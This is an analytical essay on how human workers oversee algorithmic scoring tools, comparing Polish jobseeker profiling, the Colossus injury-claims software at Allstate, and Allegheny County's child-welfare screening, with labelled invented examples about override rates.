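Polish employment counsellors had to use their profiling tool, unlike Pennsylvania's judges, who could pass a sentence without noticing their risk tool. From 2014 to 2019, counsellors put every registered unemployed person through a computer-based interview that sorted people into three groups with different rights to help. Counsellors could change the result, but in the system's first half-year they accepted it in 99.4 percent of cases.

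The way counsellors conducted the interviews gave them a good deal of influence over the result before it appeared, which makes their apparent, almost complete deference to it harder to interpret.

### From interview to profile

Before 2014, Polish law listed groups in particular difficulty, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed, and staff decided which of their members to help. The government promised that a points system would make these decisions uniform across the country. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2020) analysed the system's questionnaire and its scoring, which the labour ministry had tried to keep secret.

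The profile was based on 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers from registration data, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked the other 16 questions and ticked answers from fixed lists. Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". Being a woman added one point. The software added up the points, to a maximum of 155, and proposed a profile.

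| Points | Profile | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | I | Mainly job placement, with training or a business start-up subsidy in "justified" cases |
| 23 to 59 | II | The widest range, including placement, counselling, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| 60 or more | III | Outsourced services and two kinds of optional programme, both scarce |

About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile and in practice often got no help. But they also didn't have to look for work and kept their free health insurance, so this profile was the best result for someone who had registered only to get the insurance.

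Most countries that profile jobseekers statistically estimate the chance of long-term unemployment, which they can later check against what happened. Poland instead gave jobseekers points meant to measure employability, which it treated as a hidden personal quality, like intelligence in a psychological test. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that the designers never properly tested whether the points measured employability, so nobody can tell how many results counsellors should have changed.

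To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and a message in green reminded her that the system registered every change. The jobseeker could not appeal. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers so that jobseekers couldn't pick the ones that would get them more help. One jobseeker didn't know which profile they had been assigned, and told researchers that the counsellor had simply started asking questions.

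Dziennik Internautów, an online magazine, published a leaked questionnaire, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish activist group, won a court case in 2016 that forced the ministry to disclose the system's algorithm. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament specified the personal data it used. The Supreme Audit Office found that excluding jobseekers in the third profile from most programmes was discriminatory. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that the government would scrap profiling by December 2019. The findings below therefore describe a tool that Polish offices no longer use.

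### Answers that didn't fit the list

Over seven years, the Warsaw researchers gathered the questionnaire, the ministry's handbook and its internal statistical reports, and interviewed people who had designed the tool, as well as counsellors, managers and jobseekers. In 2019 they also surveyed one randomly selected counsellor in each of 190 employment offices, which were chosen to represent areas with different unemployment rates. Their findings about the profiling interviews come mostly from people's accounts, so they are weaker evidence of what happened than the recordings from Douglas County.

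The accounts agree that counsellors often departed from the standard interview. In the survey, 82 percent of counsellors said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 62 percent said they changed the order that often. None said they never helped jobseekers understand the questions. An experienced counsellor said "we need to steer" the conversation when asking what a person could do to improve their chances of work. The hidden list of answers ranged from part-time work to moving abroad. Jobseekers who were willing to move abroad but didn't think to mention it got no credit unless the counsellor brought it up.

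Jobseekers' answers often matched none of the available options. In the survey, 61 percent of counsellors had this problem in at least half of their interviews. The list of reasons for struggling to find work had more than 20 entries, but it left out homelessness and a criminal record and had no "other" option. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes three ways counsellors dealt with a homeless jobseeker. Some ticked the closest option. One of them chose "too much competition" if the only obstacle was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if the person was dirty. Others asked more questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Others made sure that the person was assigned to the third profile, whatever the score.

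Only the last of these practices starts from the desired result. A counsellor who ticks "too much competition" may not know how it affects the total, and most rewording was presumably an attempt to be understood. But *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that some Polish staff adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected from the office. Others treated the computer as the decision-maker, or used profiling as one part of a broader assessment. It gives no numbers for these groups.

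An invented jobseeker, Marta, shows how much room there was. Her answers to 21 of the questions add up to 50 points. The points given below for the other three questions are the real ones.

| Question | What Marta says | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your main reason for registering? | "I need a job, and I need the insurance." | Help getting work: 0 | Health insurance: 4 |
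| Would you register if you were already insured? | "I might, if you had any jobs." | Yes: 0 | No: 4 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own? | "Not without you." | Has a chance but needs support: 0 | No chance, the office should find work: 7 |
| Total | | 50, profile II | 65, profile III |

Marta can apply for training only under the generous reading. The strict reading also excuses her from looking for a job she says she wants. Neither reading is a lie, and neither is recorded as an override. Marta can't object to the ticks because she doesn't see them.

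Counsellors did not ask some of the questions. A counsellor who knew that a person had turned down several job offers might conclude that he wasn't motivated and tick the answer herself, although he could have had good reasons for refusing. She had little time to find out, since the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. The following year, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less.

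### Four influences on oversight

Counsellors could still change a result afterwards if they disliked it, but few did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) examined why in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, and found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. The researchers attribute this reluctance partly to policy and organisation, and partly to workarounds that made open correction unnecessary. *How Context Matters*, published in July 2025, develops this into a framework of four influences on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Some of the earlier Polish findings fit each of these influences.

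The handbook let counsellors override a jobseeker's profile when his attitude didn't seem to match his answers. This policy encourages counsellors to catch people who are gaming the interview more than to help honest people whose points put them in the wrong profile.

How much time a counsellor had depended on how the work was organised. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. Typing a justification for even ten of them would have taken a large part of the afternoon.

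Professionalism includes a counsellor's idea of what her job is. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in the third profile, because this left her time for those she could help. She believed that many people in the third profile were ill or didn't want a job. A counsellor who sees her work this way has little reason to move anyone out of that profile, even if she could do so in ten seconds.

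The green message is an example of technology. It appeared at the moment of decision and reminded the counsellor that a change would be visible to others. It could equally be called policy, and the 2022 article did put electronic surveillance under that heading. In practice, an agency can alter any of the four without replacing its counsellors, which matters more than where the boundaries between them lie.

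### Why cognitive bias is an incomplete explanation

If automation bias were the main problem, training counsellors to be more critical might help. But many Polish counsellors were critical already. The 2019 survey asked what they did when a result seemed wrong to them:

| When the result seemed wrong | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Mostly corrected it | 40% |
| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
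| Mostly left it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

A third of them mostly or always left results unchanged even when they thought the results were wrong. Automation bias doesn't explain this, because they had noticed the problem, as had the Allegheny screeners who followed scores to avoid trouble.

However, the survey can't rule out cognitive bias. Its question covers only results that seemed wrong to counsellors, and if they trusted the computer too much, fewer results would have seemed wrong. The framework explains why people stay silent about errors they notice, but it accounts less well for errors they miss. Five-minute interviews probably produced many errors of both kinds.

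The ministry attributed the low number of corrections partly to context. Its internal reports acknowledged that staff avoided making them, and it later added a list of ready-made justifications to make corrections easier. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think that corrections probably became more common after the first months, but they stayed below 4 percent. Any rise could suggest that the burden of typing had discouraged counsellors from making corrections. It could also reflect the end of the initial rush to profile everyone already registered, or staff's growing experience with the tool.

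### How acceptance became evidence

The ministry also treated the low number of changes as a sign that the points measured employability. It took the absence of "mass opposition" from staff as a reason to think the algorithm worked. A proper test would have compared the points with another indicator of employability, such as how soon people found jobs. Relying on acceptance by staff was circular, because the green message and the required justification had discouraged them from making changes.

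In public, the ministry used scientific language, referring to variables, a standardised questionnaire and a trial on 6,605 unemployed people. It also cited Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how closely the answers on a scale are related. The statistic can't show what a scale measures, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues argue that the Polish scale didn't meet its assumptions.

*The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024) examines how statistical profiling, a disputed tool, comes to be seen as legitimate in France's public employment service. The Polish survey, by contrast, covered what counsellors did with individual results. The two questions are connected, at least in Poland, because each time a tired counsellor clicked "accept", she added to a statistic that her ministry could read as approval. This could also be called "stealth"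 legitimization, though the Polish system never became widely accepted and ended in public controversy.

### A Dutch tool with a different job

Other countries used their tools differently. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024), a systematic review of effects on caseworkers and jobseekers, examines how much discretion caseworkers have, how jobseekers can challenge a result, how transparent the system is, and how scores affect the allocation of resources. In Poland, caseworkers had discretion, but it was awkward to use openly. Jobseekers could not appeal, the formula was secret until the leak and the court case, and the profile restricted which programmes a person could get.

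The Dutch Work Profiler differs on at least two of these points. In *Time to Question if We Should*, a report on a May 2020 workshop, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues explain that the tool estimates the probability that a person will still be unemployed within the next 12 months. The employment service uses the estimate to decide who gets face-to-face help first, because it can't afford to offer this to everyone. Counsellors see more information about the result than just a score, and workshop participants described the tool as an early assessment that doesn't prescribe what to do.

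If Dutch counsellors do use the tool that way, an override rate would mean very little, because the tool prescribes nothing for them to override. It could still influence them, for example by leading them to expect less of a person with a poor estimate. But the description came from a discussion among researchers, developers and officials, so it has the same weakness as a manual. Delobelle and colleagues report no observation of Dutch counsellors at work.

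They also mention the Austrian jobseeker algorithm, which officials had called a "second opinion". It had not gone beyond a test run when they wrote. They warn that such an opinion can become the first one in practice, and cite Poland's 99.4 percent as a case where this happened "even if counselors knew that the profile was erroneous". The survey supports this claim about knowledge for some counsellors, but the percentage can't, because the software recorded only what people clicked, not what they knew.

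### Deference, agreement or earlier adjustment

The survey and the ministry's figures can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose "mostly corrected" means three times in four and "mostly left" means one time in four. Counsellors then corrected about 59 percent of the results that seemed wrong to them. If they changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles, about 1 result in 100 seemed wrong. At 4 percent, the highest the later share could have been, it would be about 7 in 100. (This mixes figures from different years and counts every counsellor equally, however many people each one profiled.)

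The questionnaire had no place to record homelessness, so it would be surprising if counsellors were satisfied with it 93 to 99 percent of the time. They may have exaggerated how often they made corrections, since few people like to tell a researcher that they knowingly left a mistake in someone's file. If so, counsellors silently complied more often than the survey suggests.

Alternatively, counsellors may have dealt with most disagreements while ticking the answers. A counsellor who reads Marta's remarks generously because she thinks Marta should get training will be content with profile II. She sincerely accepts the result, but she helped to produce it. This could have been common, given how many answers needed interpretation. The evidence that counsellors did it deliberately is much thinner, and consists of a few interviews and an unquantified remark by HIIG.

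A third possibility is that many counsellors had no opinion about the profile. With 60 people to see in a day, a counsellor might read out the questions, tick the boxes and accept the resulting profile. This is still deference, even though she had no different judgment to set aside. Such deference seems most likely in the first months, when offices had to profile everyone on their books, and the 99.4 percent figure comes from that period.

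Counsellors could also leave a profile alone because they could sometimes get a client help, such as a course, without changing it. In justified cases, the law let offices give people in the first profile some of the help meant for the second. One manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because they were likely to find work and would raise the office's results, which brought bonuses. He called this "picking raisins". The third profile had no such exception, so overrides presumably mattered most for people in it who wanted help.

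Pure deference is therefore the least convincing explanation for the Polish figure, and plain agreement isn't much better. Rushed acceptance probably accounts for much of the figure in the first half-year, and adjustment during the interview for an unknown share throughout. Separating these explanations would have required recording a sample of interviews and comparing what jobseekers said with what counsellors ticked. Poland no longer uses the system, so nobody can do this there now, but an employment service that still uses a scored interview could.

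## Insurance adjusters and the Colossus valuation software

Insurance adjusters put prices on injuries long before they had software to help them. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross studied their work in *Settled Out of Court*, first published in 1970, with statistics from claim files closed in 1962. In the revised edition, Ross (1980) argued that ordinary people meet the law mainly through settlements, not trials. Its epilogue cites a federal study of 16 insurers that supported him. Of the claimants these insurers paid, a third had sued, 3 percent had started a trial, and 1 percent had obtained a verdict.

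Because so few claims reached a verdict, the adjuster's interpretation of the law usually mattered more than a judge's. *Insurance Claims Complaints* (Ross, 1975) describes adjusters as low-level employees, usually without legal training, who have discretion because they work far from their supervisors, not by design.

Under negligence law, liability depends on whether each driver took reasonable care, which can be hard to establish after a crash. Staff at an insurer that Ross called Acme used simpler rules. If two drivers told conflicting stories and there was no witness, the company believed its own customer. If both cars had been moving in a parking lot, it usually denied liability. With these rules, staff could close a file without finding out what had happened.

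These rules applied to damaged cars. In injury claims, Ross found that adjusters stretched the principles of liability, because settlements included an allowance for the nuisance and danger of a lawsuit. An adjuster might therefore pay something on a claim that a court would probably have rejected.

Complainants could change the amount of damages more easily than a finding on liability. Ross analysed 304 complaints that Acme's head office handled in 1972 and early 1973. Of the people who disputed the amount of damages, 76 percent got more money, compared with 18 percent of those who disputed a finding on liability. Only 13 of the 304 complaints concerned injuries from car accidents, so these figures mostly reflect property claims.

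### From an injury to a settlement range

A common way to set compensation for pain was to multiply the claimant's medical bills and lost wages by three, four or even ten. In *The Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages*, a law review note that defends the software, Bonnett (2005) points out that someone with a strained neck may have the same bills as someone with a broken rib, who hurts with every breath. And if two people miss the same amount of work, the one with the higher wage gets more for the same pain.

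Colossus replaced the multiplier with a detailed description of the injury. An Australian company developed it in the late 1980s, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) acquired it in 1996. Two documents explain how it worked. One is the regulators' agreement with the insurer Allstate, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). The other is *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America. Mark Romano had been Allstate's in-house expert on Colossus.

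1. The adjuster gathers the medical records and organises the details for entry, sometimes on a form called a dissection sheet.
2. She selects from about 600 injury codes and enters the treatment and the prognosis, which covers whether the person still has complaints and will need more care.
3. The program applies about 10,000 rules to turn these entries into "trauma severity points", which run from zero to hundreds of thousands.
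4. A curve converts the points into dollars for "general damages", mainly pain and suffering. The insurer sets a separate curve for each region.
5. The program adds the medical bills and lost wages that the adjuster has entered, and reduces the total by any share of the blame she has assigned to the injured person. She gets a range, with a low end usually 20 percent below the high end.

Insurers call setting the curve "tuning". First, experienced adjusters agree on values for hypothetical claims. The insurer then enters a sample of closed claims and compares the program's figures with the actual payments. Later it updates the curve from recent settlements. The main measure is the payment rate, the total the insurer paid divided by the total Colossus recommended, using the high end of each range.

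### One claim, four ranges

Suppose Nora sprains her neck when a driver hits her car from behind. She has six weeks of physiotherapy, $3,000 in medical bills and $1,000 in lost wages. Her doctor's last note reads "much improved, some stiffness, come back if it persists". The adjuster has to choose a prognosis code. Romano and Hunter mention one for an injury that has resolved without complaint and another for continuing complaints that need future treatment, and Nora's condition is somewhere in between.

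In this invented example, the first code gives 300 points and the second gives 400. Each point is worth $20 at the high end, or $16 if the insurer has lowered the curve by 20 percent.

| Prognosis code and curve | Points | Range for pain and suffering | Range with bills and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing complaint, original curve | 400 | $6,400 to $8,000 | $10,400 to $12,000 |
| Resolved, original curve | 300 | $4,800 to $6,000 | $8,800 to $10,000 |
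| Continuing complaint, lower curve | 400 | $5,120 to $6,400 | $9,120 to $10,400 |
| Resolved, lower curve | 300 | $3,840 to $4,800 | $7,840 to $8,800 |

The adjuster's choice of code moves the high end of the range by $2,000 on the original curve. The insurer's change to the curve moves the high end by $1,600 if the adjuster chooses the more generous code. The adjuster could also decide that Nora braked too suddenly and was 10 percent to blame, which would cut the first range to between $9,360 and $10,800.

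A reviewer could find a questionable code by comparing it with the doctor's note, but couldn't detect the lower curve from Nora's file, because every entry about her would be correct. The curve also applies to everyone in the region. If 5,000 people had claims like Nora's and settled at the high end, the change would save the insurer $8 million.

### The examination of Allstate

By 2009, claimants, their lawyers and consumer advocates had long accused Allstate of using Colossus to underpay claims. That March, regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began a joint examination of the company. The examination took 18 months, and Claims Journal reported in October 2010 that 45 states had joined the resulting settlement.

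The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the work. They reviewed over a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million injury claims, and interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees. They did not open individual claim files, because the plan left that step to the lead regulators' judgment and they decided it wasn't necessary.

The regulators concluded that they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims" and said they had made no finding about any particular claim. The data could have revealed some broad patterns, but without the medical records the examiners couldn't check whether adjusters had chosen the right codes. In the data, Nora's claim would have appeared as a resolved neck sprain with a payment inside the range.

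According to the agreement, Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90 percent of these within the "Evaluation Range". An experienced employee called an evaluation consultant set that range after reviewing the file, talking to the adjuster, and considering Colossus among other things. The agreement doesn't report how often the consultant's range matched the program's, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how closely Allstate followed Colossus. The examiners found no evidence of a rule requiring adjusters to settle within the program's range.

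The main criticism concerned tuning, which Allstate had not done the same way in all 119 of its tuning regions. Steven Nachman, a New York regulator, told CLM, an association for claims professionals, that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning. Some entered unnecessary data and left out important data, such as jury verdicts. The agreement, however, reports no evidence of improprieties in any particular selection of claims or tuning. Both statements could be true if the managers had no clear rules to break.

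Allstate neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. Its $10 million went into a fund, mainly to train state examiners to review claims software, and none of it was for claimants. The company also agreed to

- tell claimants that it might use Colossus
- have no rule that adjusters must settle based solely on the program's value
- give adjusters no incentives to settle above or below that value
- put its injury claims practices in one manual
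- follow a central procedure for tuning, with internal audits.

Read literally, the agreement's ban on incentives would allow a bonus for settling exactly at the program's value, which is the kind of reward most likely to make adjusters follow the software. *Claims Journal* described the ban as covering incentives to settle "at or near" the value, which would have been a more useful rule but isn't what the agreement says.

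### A target that can lower itself

Under the new procedure, Allstate would review each region's curve every 12 to 18 months and usually adjust it if the payment rate was below 0.98 or above 1.02. Allstate aimed for a rate close to 1.00, with no more than half of claims settling above the recommended value. Staff could exclude an unusual claim only if a factor not included in Colossus had significantly influenced the payment, and head office had to recheck at least a tenth of the exclusions.

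These rules limit arbitrary exclusions, but the target itself could push values down. Suppose adjusters settle inside the range and pay, on average, 90 percent of the high end, a payment rate of 0.90. The insurer then lowers the curve until the new high end matches what it paid. If adjusters settle inside the new range, the next review lowers the curve again. Romano and Hunter make the related point that a target based on the high end pushes adjusters to settle below it.

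Adjusters can stop this decline by paying above the range when a claim deserves it, and claimants can help by refusing low offers. Someone with a lawyer can presumably refuse more easily than someone who needs the money for rent. The agreement doesn't give the payment rates the examiners found, so it doesn't show whether values at Allstate fell this way.

Tuning from past settlements can also preserve an old mistake. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) argued in a letter to regulators that tuning is cumulative and that Allstate would have to set up the program afresh to remove the effects of earlier decisions. If an insurer starts with values that are 20 percent too low and its adjusters follow them, the resulting settlements will seem to confirm those values.

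Including more jury verdicts might help, but there are few of them. Bonnett considers them too unpredictable to be a good guide to ordinary settlements, while Romano and Hunter see them as the best evidence of what a claim is worth. Both views have some merit. Jurors have no stake in the payment, but the claims that reach a jury are probably unusual.

### Romano's account

Romano had been responsible for tuning Colossus at Allstate and its subsidiary Encompass, but the examiners never interviewed him. He and J. Robert Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, describe several ways an insurer could reduce its offers, such as lowering the whole curve by a chosen percentage or leaving expensive settlements out of the tuning sample.

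The insurer could also influence what adjusters enter. In one example, a radiologist and a specialist both diagnose a herniated disc. The insurer has trained the adjuster to check whether the disc is compressing the spine. If the reports don't mention compression, she may enter a soft-tissue injury instead, which produces a much lower valuation range. Adjusters can also enter medical bills that another program has already reduced, or assign the claimant some of the blame without telling him.

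Much of *Low Ball* describes what insurers *can* do, and it doesn't estimate how many claims Allstate underpaid. Romano was more direct in a Chicago Tribune interview, reported in Yerak's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*. He said the skewing began when the company installed the program and continued through the exclusion of claims and the choice of injury codes. He admitted he had felt he was "hurting policyholders and claimants". Allstate replied that its claims handling complied with state laws and helped give people fair and timely payments.

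Romano and Hunter also criticise the examination because the agreement mentions no analysis of Allstate's data entry. The criticism is fair, and this omission is probably the examination's greatest weakness. As part of the remedy, the agreement did require checks on whether staff had entered data accurately, but it assigned them to Allstate's own internal auditors.

### Savings or consistency?

CSC publicly argued that Colossus made injury valuations consistent. In *"Colossus" Personal Injury Software* (Harleston 1999), a note for Connecticut legislators, a CSC executive explains that insurers use the program to "standardize the values" of injuries. Bonnett goes further and argues that using it shows good faith, because adjusters have to examine each injury in detail and can compare it with the company's past payments. She explained that she relied mainly on insurance industry sources because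 insurers know how the program works.

In an appendix to *Low Ball*, Hunter quotes documents from a class action, *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*. In one presentation, CSC described what Colossus "really" does as lowering payouts, with average savings of 19.8 percent. In another document, CSC advised consultants to replace "savings" with a vaguer word, such as "consistency" or "benefit", because senior managers at insurers didn't like the term. According to an Allstate memo, the company had tuned Colossus about 20 percent below what its regions had been paying on average.

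These documents are strong evidence that insurers bought the program to save money, but lower payments aren't necessarily unfair. Allstate had redesigned its claims process after finding that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and payments across the industry. If it had been paying too much, some savings would be legitimate. Nobody has an independent measure of what a sprained neck is worth, so a 20 percent cut can't by itself prove underpayment.

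A uniform cut is still hard to defend as a correction. Suppose two people have the same injury, and one adjuster would have paid $12,000 and the other $8,000. A consistent program might give both people $10,000. If the insurer lowers every valuation by 20 percent, both get $8,000. The cut makes the payments no more consistent, and the person whose adjuster would have paid too little still gets $8,000.

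### How free adjusters were to leave the range

The court documents also include notes from an employee of Westfield, another insurer, who asked other companies how they used Colossus. Most of the notes appear to date from 1999. The table combines them with the Allstate memo.

| Insurer | When an adjuster could pay more than Colossus recommended |
|---|---|
| Allstate | When the amount was within her own authority |
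| St. Paul | When she chose to, though reports could show whether she complied |
| Motorist Mutual | With a supervisor's approval |
| Ohio Casualty | When a manager waived Colossus, for many claims of up to $100,000 |

Under the strictest approach, which industry staff called the "hammer", adjusters had to use Colossus on every qualifying claim and stay within its range. Workers using the same program had very different amounts of freedom. According to the memo, adjusters and consultants at Allstate usually wanted to stay within or below the range even though they were allowed to pay more.

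These notes record what one insurer's employee heard from others, and Hunter chose which parts to quote. They may also be out of date. They are useful mainly because the speakers were comparing methods with colleagues and had little reason to try to appear flexible to regulators.

### Where the discretion went

Adjusters kept some discretion in choosing which codes to enter into Colossus. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a rival program, told potential customers that the savings from Colossus eventually fell to between 1 and 7 percent at most companies. ISO said this happened because adjusters learned which answers produced the amount they needed to settle a claim. It reported that many boasted that they knew how to "outsmart Colossus". Caseworkers in Wisconsin edited their answers for similar reasons.

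ISO had a motive to exaggerate the problem because its own program recorded every attempt and could alert a supervisor when an adjuster ran a claim eight or ten times. The alerts could deter manipulation but might also discourage honest corrections, much as the monthly reviews in Allegheny discouraged some overrides.

Romano describes adjusters choosing codes that lower the range, while ISO describes them choosing codes that raise it. Both could have happened in the same office. An adjuster might follow her training on a disputed disc injury, then later that day look for a higher figure to satisfy another claimant with a persistent lawyer.

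**Calibration.** Other discretion moved to the people who set the curve, who decide what a severity point is worth without meeting any claimants. CSC could recommend a curve, but its contracts left the decision to the insurer. At Allstate, regional managers had considerable influence over tuning until the 2010 agreement gave the decision to a senior manager at head office. This probably made tuning more uniform, but it also gave head office more power over every region's payments.

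Frontline adjusters affect the curve only through their settlements. If they all start paying more for broken wrists, the next tuning should raise the value of a broken wrist, unless someone excludes those claims.

Under the "hammer" approach, adjusters lost much of their discretion over the final offer. At Allstate, by contrast, the adjuster negotiated within a range set by the evaluation consultant, so some of her discretion moved to a more experienced colleague. An observer who saw only that she couldn't change the range might wrongly conclude that the software had set it.

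### What each witness could know

There is little reason to doubt that insurers could lower the curve to achieve a chosen saving. The evidence is most convincing here because people with opposing interests agree. Romano claimed that insurers could do this, and CSC's director of Colossus services agreed in a deposition that tuning could be set to "potentially achieve" a saving of 15 percent. The regulators' description of the curve is compatible with both accounts.

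Whether Allstate used Colossus to underpay people is less certain. The regulators had the widest access, but they did not review the claim files, and they negotiated the agreement with the company they were examining. Romano had taken part in the tuning, and he damaged his reputation by describing his role. He had also sued Allstate over medical leave, in a case he said ended with a nominal payment, and he now campaigned for stricter regulation. He worked for the Federation without pay and denied that the lawsuit was his motive. His account is useful evidence of one insurer's methods, but it can't establish how much claimants lost.

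The litigants wanted money, and their lawyers had reason to present the worst documents they could find. The documents are better evidence than the lawyers' arguments, because employees wrote many of them for their own use before the lawsuit. Vendors' promises of savings should be treated with more caution, since salespeople exaggerate. The outcomes of lawsuits don't settle the question. Romano and Hunter report that members of the *Hensley* class received more than $400 million, but a settlement isn't a finding that the claims were true. Bonnett cites a 1998 California case that Allstate won without a trial, but that decision concerned a single claimant.

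None of these accounts comes from an independent researcher who watched adjusters value real claims with Colossus. The examiners relied on demonstrations and interviews with adjusters. Kritzer (2006), in *The Commodification of Insurance Defense Practice*, came fairly close. He spent three and a half months in a Minnesota law firm that defended insurance claims, and noted that local claims staff often had very limited authority, but he was observing the lawyers. We therefore don't know how often adjusters hesitated over a code like Nora's, tried another one, or settled on a figure before opening the program.

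A regulator could recover some of this without an observer. Romano and Hunter explain that insurers can configure Colossus to save every revision of a claim. The regulator could compare the first and last versions with the medical records and ask the adjuster about any revision that changed the range.

### Scrutiny after 2010

New York began preliminary examinations of other car insurers after the settlement, and Florida's regulator warned companies that it was watching. Bonnett reported that 12 of the 20 largest insurers in North America used Colossus in 2002. According to an article CLM published around early 2011, nearly a quarter of the 100 largest American insurers used it. These figures are too old to show how many insurers use it in 2026.

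The Consumer Federation wrote in 2014 that it had seen no sign that the regulators' national association had taken further steps to correct the Allstate examination. The Federation wanted regulators to supervise the vendors directly and to consider a model law banning the use of such software to value a person's pain. The Allstate agreement and its annual compliance reviews ended at the end of 2015.

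## What decision records show about overrides

Case records in public agencies, like the claims data that regulators examined at Allstate, show results but not how workers reached them. A typical record from a child protection screening office contains the risk score, any default attached to it, the screener's recommendation and the supervisor's decision. Later entries may show whether someone reported the family again or whether a child went into care.

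The record usually omits what the screener thought before she saw the score. It may also omit earlier scores if she ran the tool more than once.

### Fifty overrides in three offices

Suppose three offices, Cedar, Elm and Hazel, each handle 1,000 reports with a tool that recommends investigating or closing each one. Each office records 50 overrides, a rate of 5 percent.

Cedar's screeners disagree with the tool on 300 reports but follow it on 250 of them. Elm's screeners disagree on only 50 and override the tool every time. Hazel's screeners also disagree on 300, but on 250 of these they change the household list or the type of allegation and rerun the tool until its result matches their judgment.

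| | Cedar | Elm | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners disagreed with the first output | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| They followed it anyway | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| They changed the entries until it agreed | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| They overrode it | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Final decisions that matched their own judgment | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The tool changed 250 decisions at Cedar and none at the other two offices. The override rate is the same in all three, so a manager can't tell from it which of the three her office resembles. The tiny share of profiles that Polish employment counsellors changed is ambiguous for the same reason.

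If the software saved every run, the records would show the changes at Hazel, but Cedar and Elm would still look the same. To tell those two apart, someone would have to hear the screeners' doubts or have the screeners enter a decision before seeing the score.

The rate also can't show whether the 50 overrides were good decisions. Later outcomes only partly help, because the decision affects them. If a screener closes a report, no investigator visits, and a child who should have gone into care may stay at home without anyone finding out.

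### When Allegheny's screen showed the wrong score

Researchers can learn more from decision records when a score changes for reasons unrelated to the family. This happened by accident in Allegheny County. After the county's tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with earlier reports as having none. Screeners saw the resulting scores for more than a year. The county later recalculated what the scores should have been.

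*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with the correct scores for decisions made up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Reports with similar displayed scores but different correct scores help show whether screeners followed the tool blindly. If they had, they would have investigated these reports at the same rate regardless of the correct score.

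Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Displayed scores that were too high made less difference to the investigation rate, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled "mandatory" on the screen, and 57 percent of those labelled that way by mistake.

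The investigations that followed support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, but they could read the same family history, so their decisions aren't a fully independent check.

The study is good evidence that screeners could reach sensible decisions despite a faulty score, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. A screener who ignored the score and read the family's records herself would produce the same pattern, because the correct score was based on those records. For example, she could see four earlier reports in the data system and recommend an investigation without noticing that the tool had counted none.

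Screeners as a group had not ignored the tool. The county investigated 58 percent of reports that would have been labeled "mandatory" before the tool arrived, and 71 percent of such reports afterwards. But after the launch, staff investigated reports that should have been labeled mandatory at about the same rate whether the displayed score was high or low, which suggests that the label itself explains little of the rise. Perhaps the tool's arrival made staff read the histories more carefully, but the records can't confirm this.

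Conditions also favoured the screeners, who still had the raw records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether people hired later would do as well. Screeners may also have often deferred to the tool, since 57 percent of wrongly labelled reports were investigated, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

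### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Overrides can widen or narrow racial gaps if screeners depart from the score more often for some families than for others. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared Allegheny staff's decisions with a simulated policy that would investigate every report scoring 15 or more and close the rest. The county has never used such a policy.

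They found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under the simulated policy and 9 points under the workers' decisions. Shortly before the paper appeared, county employees told the researchers that they had used the wrong data files and that some of the identification numbers for children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran everything on corrected data:

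| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (from January 2015) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, simulated for the same period | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

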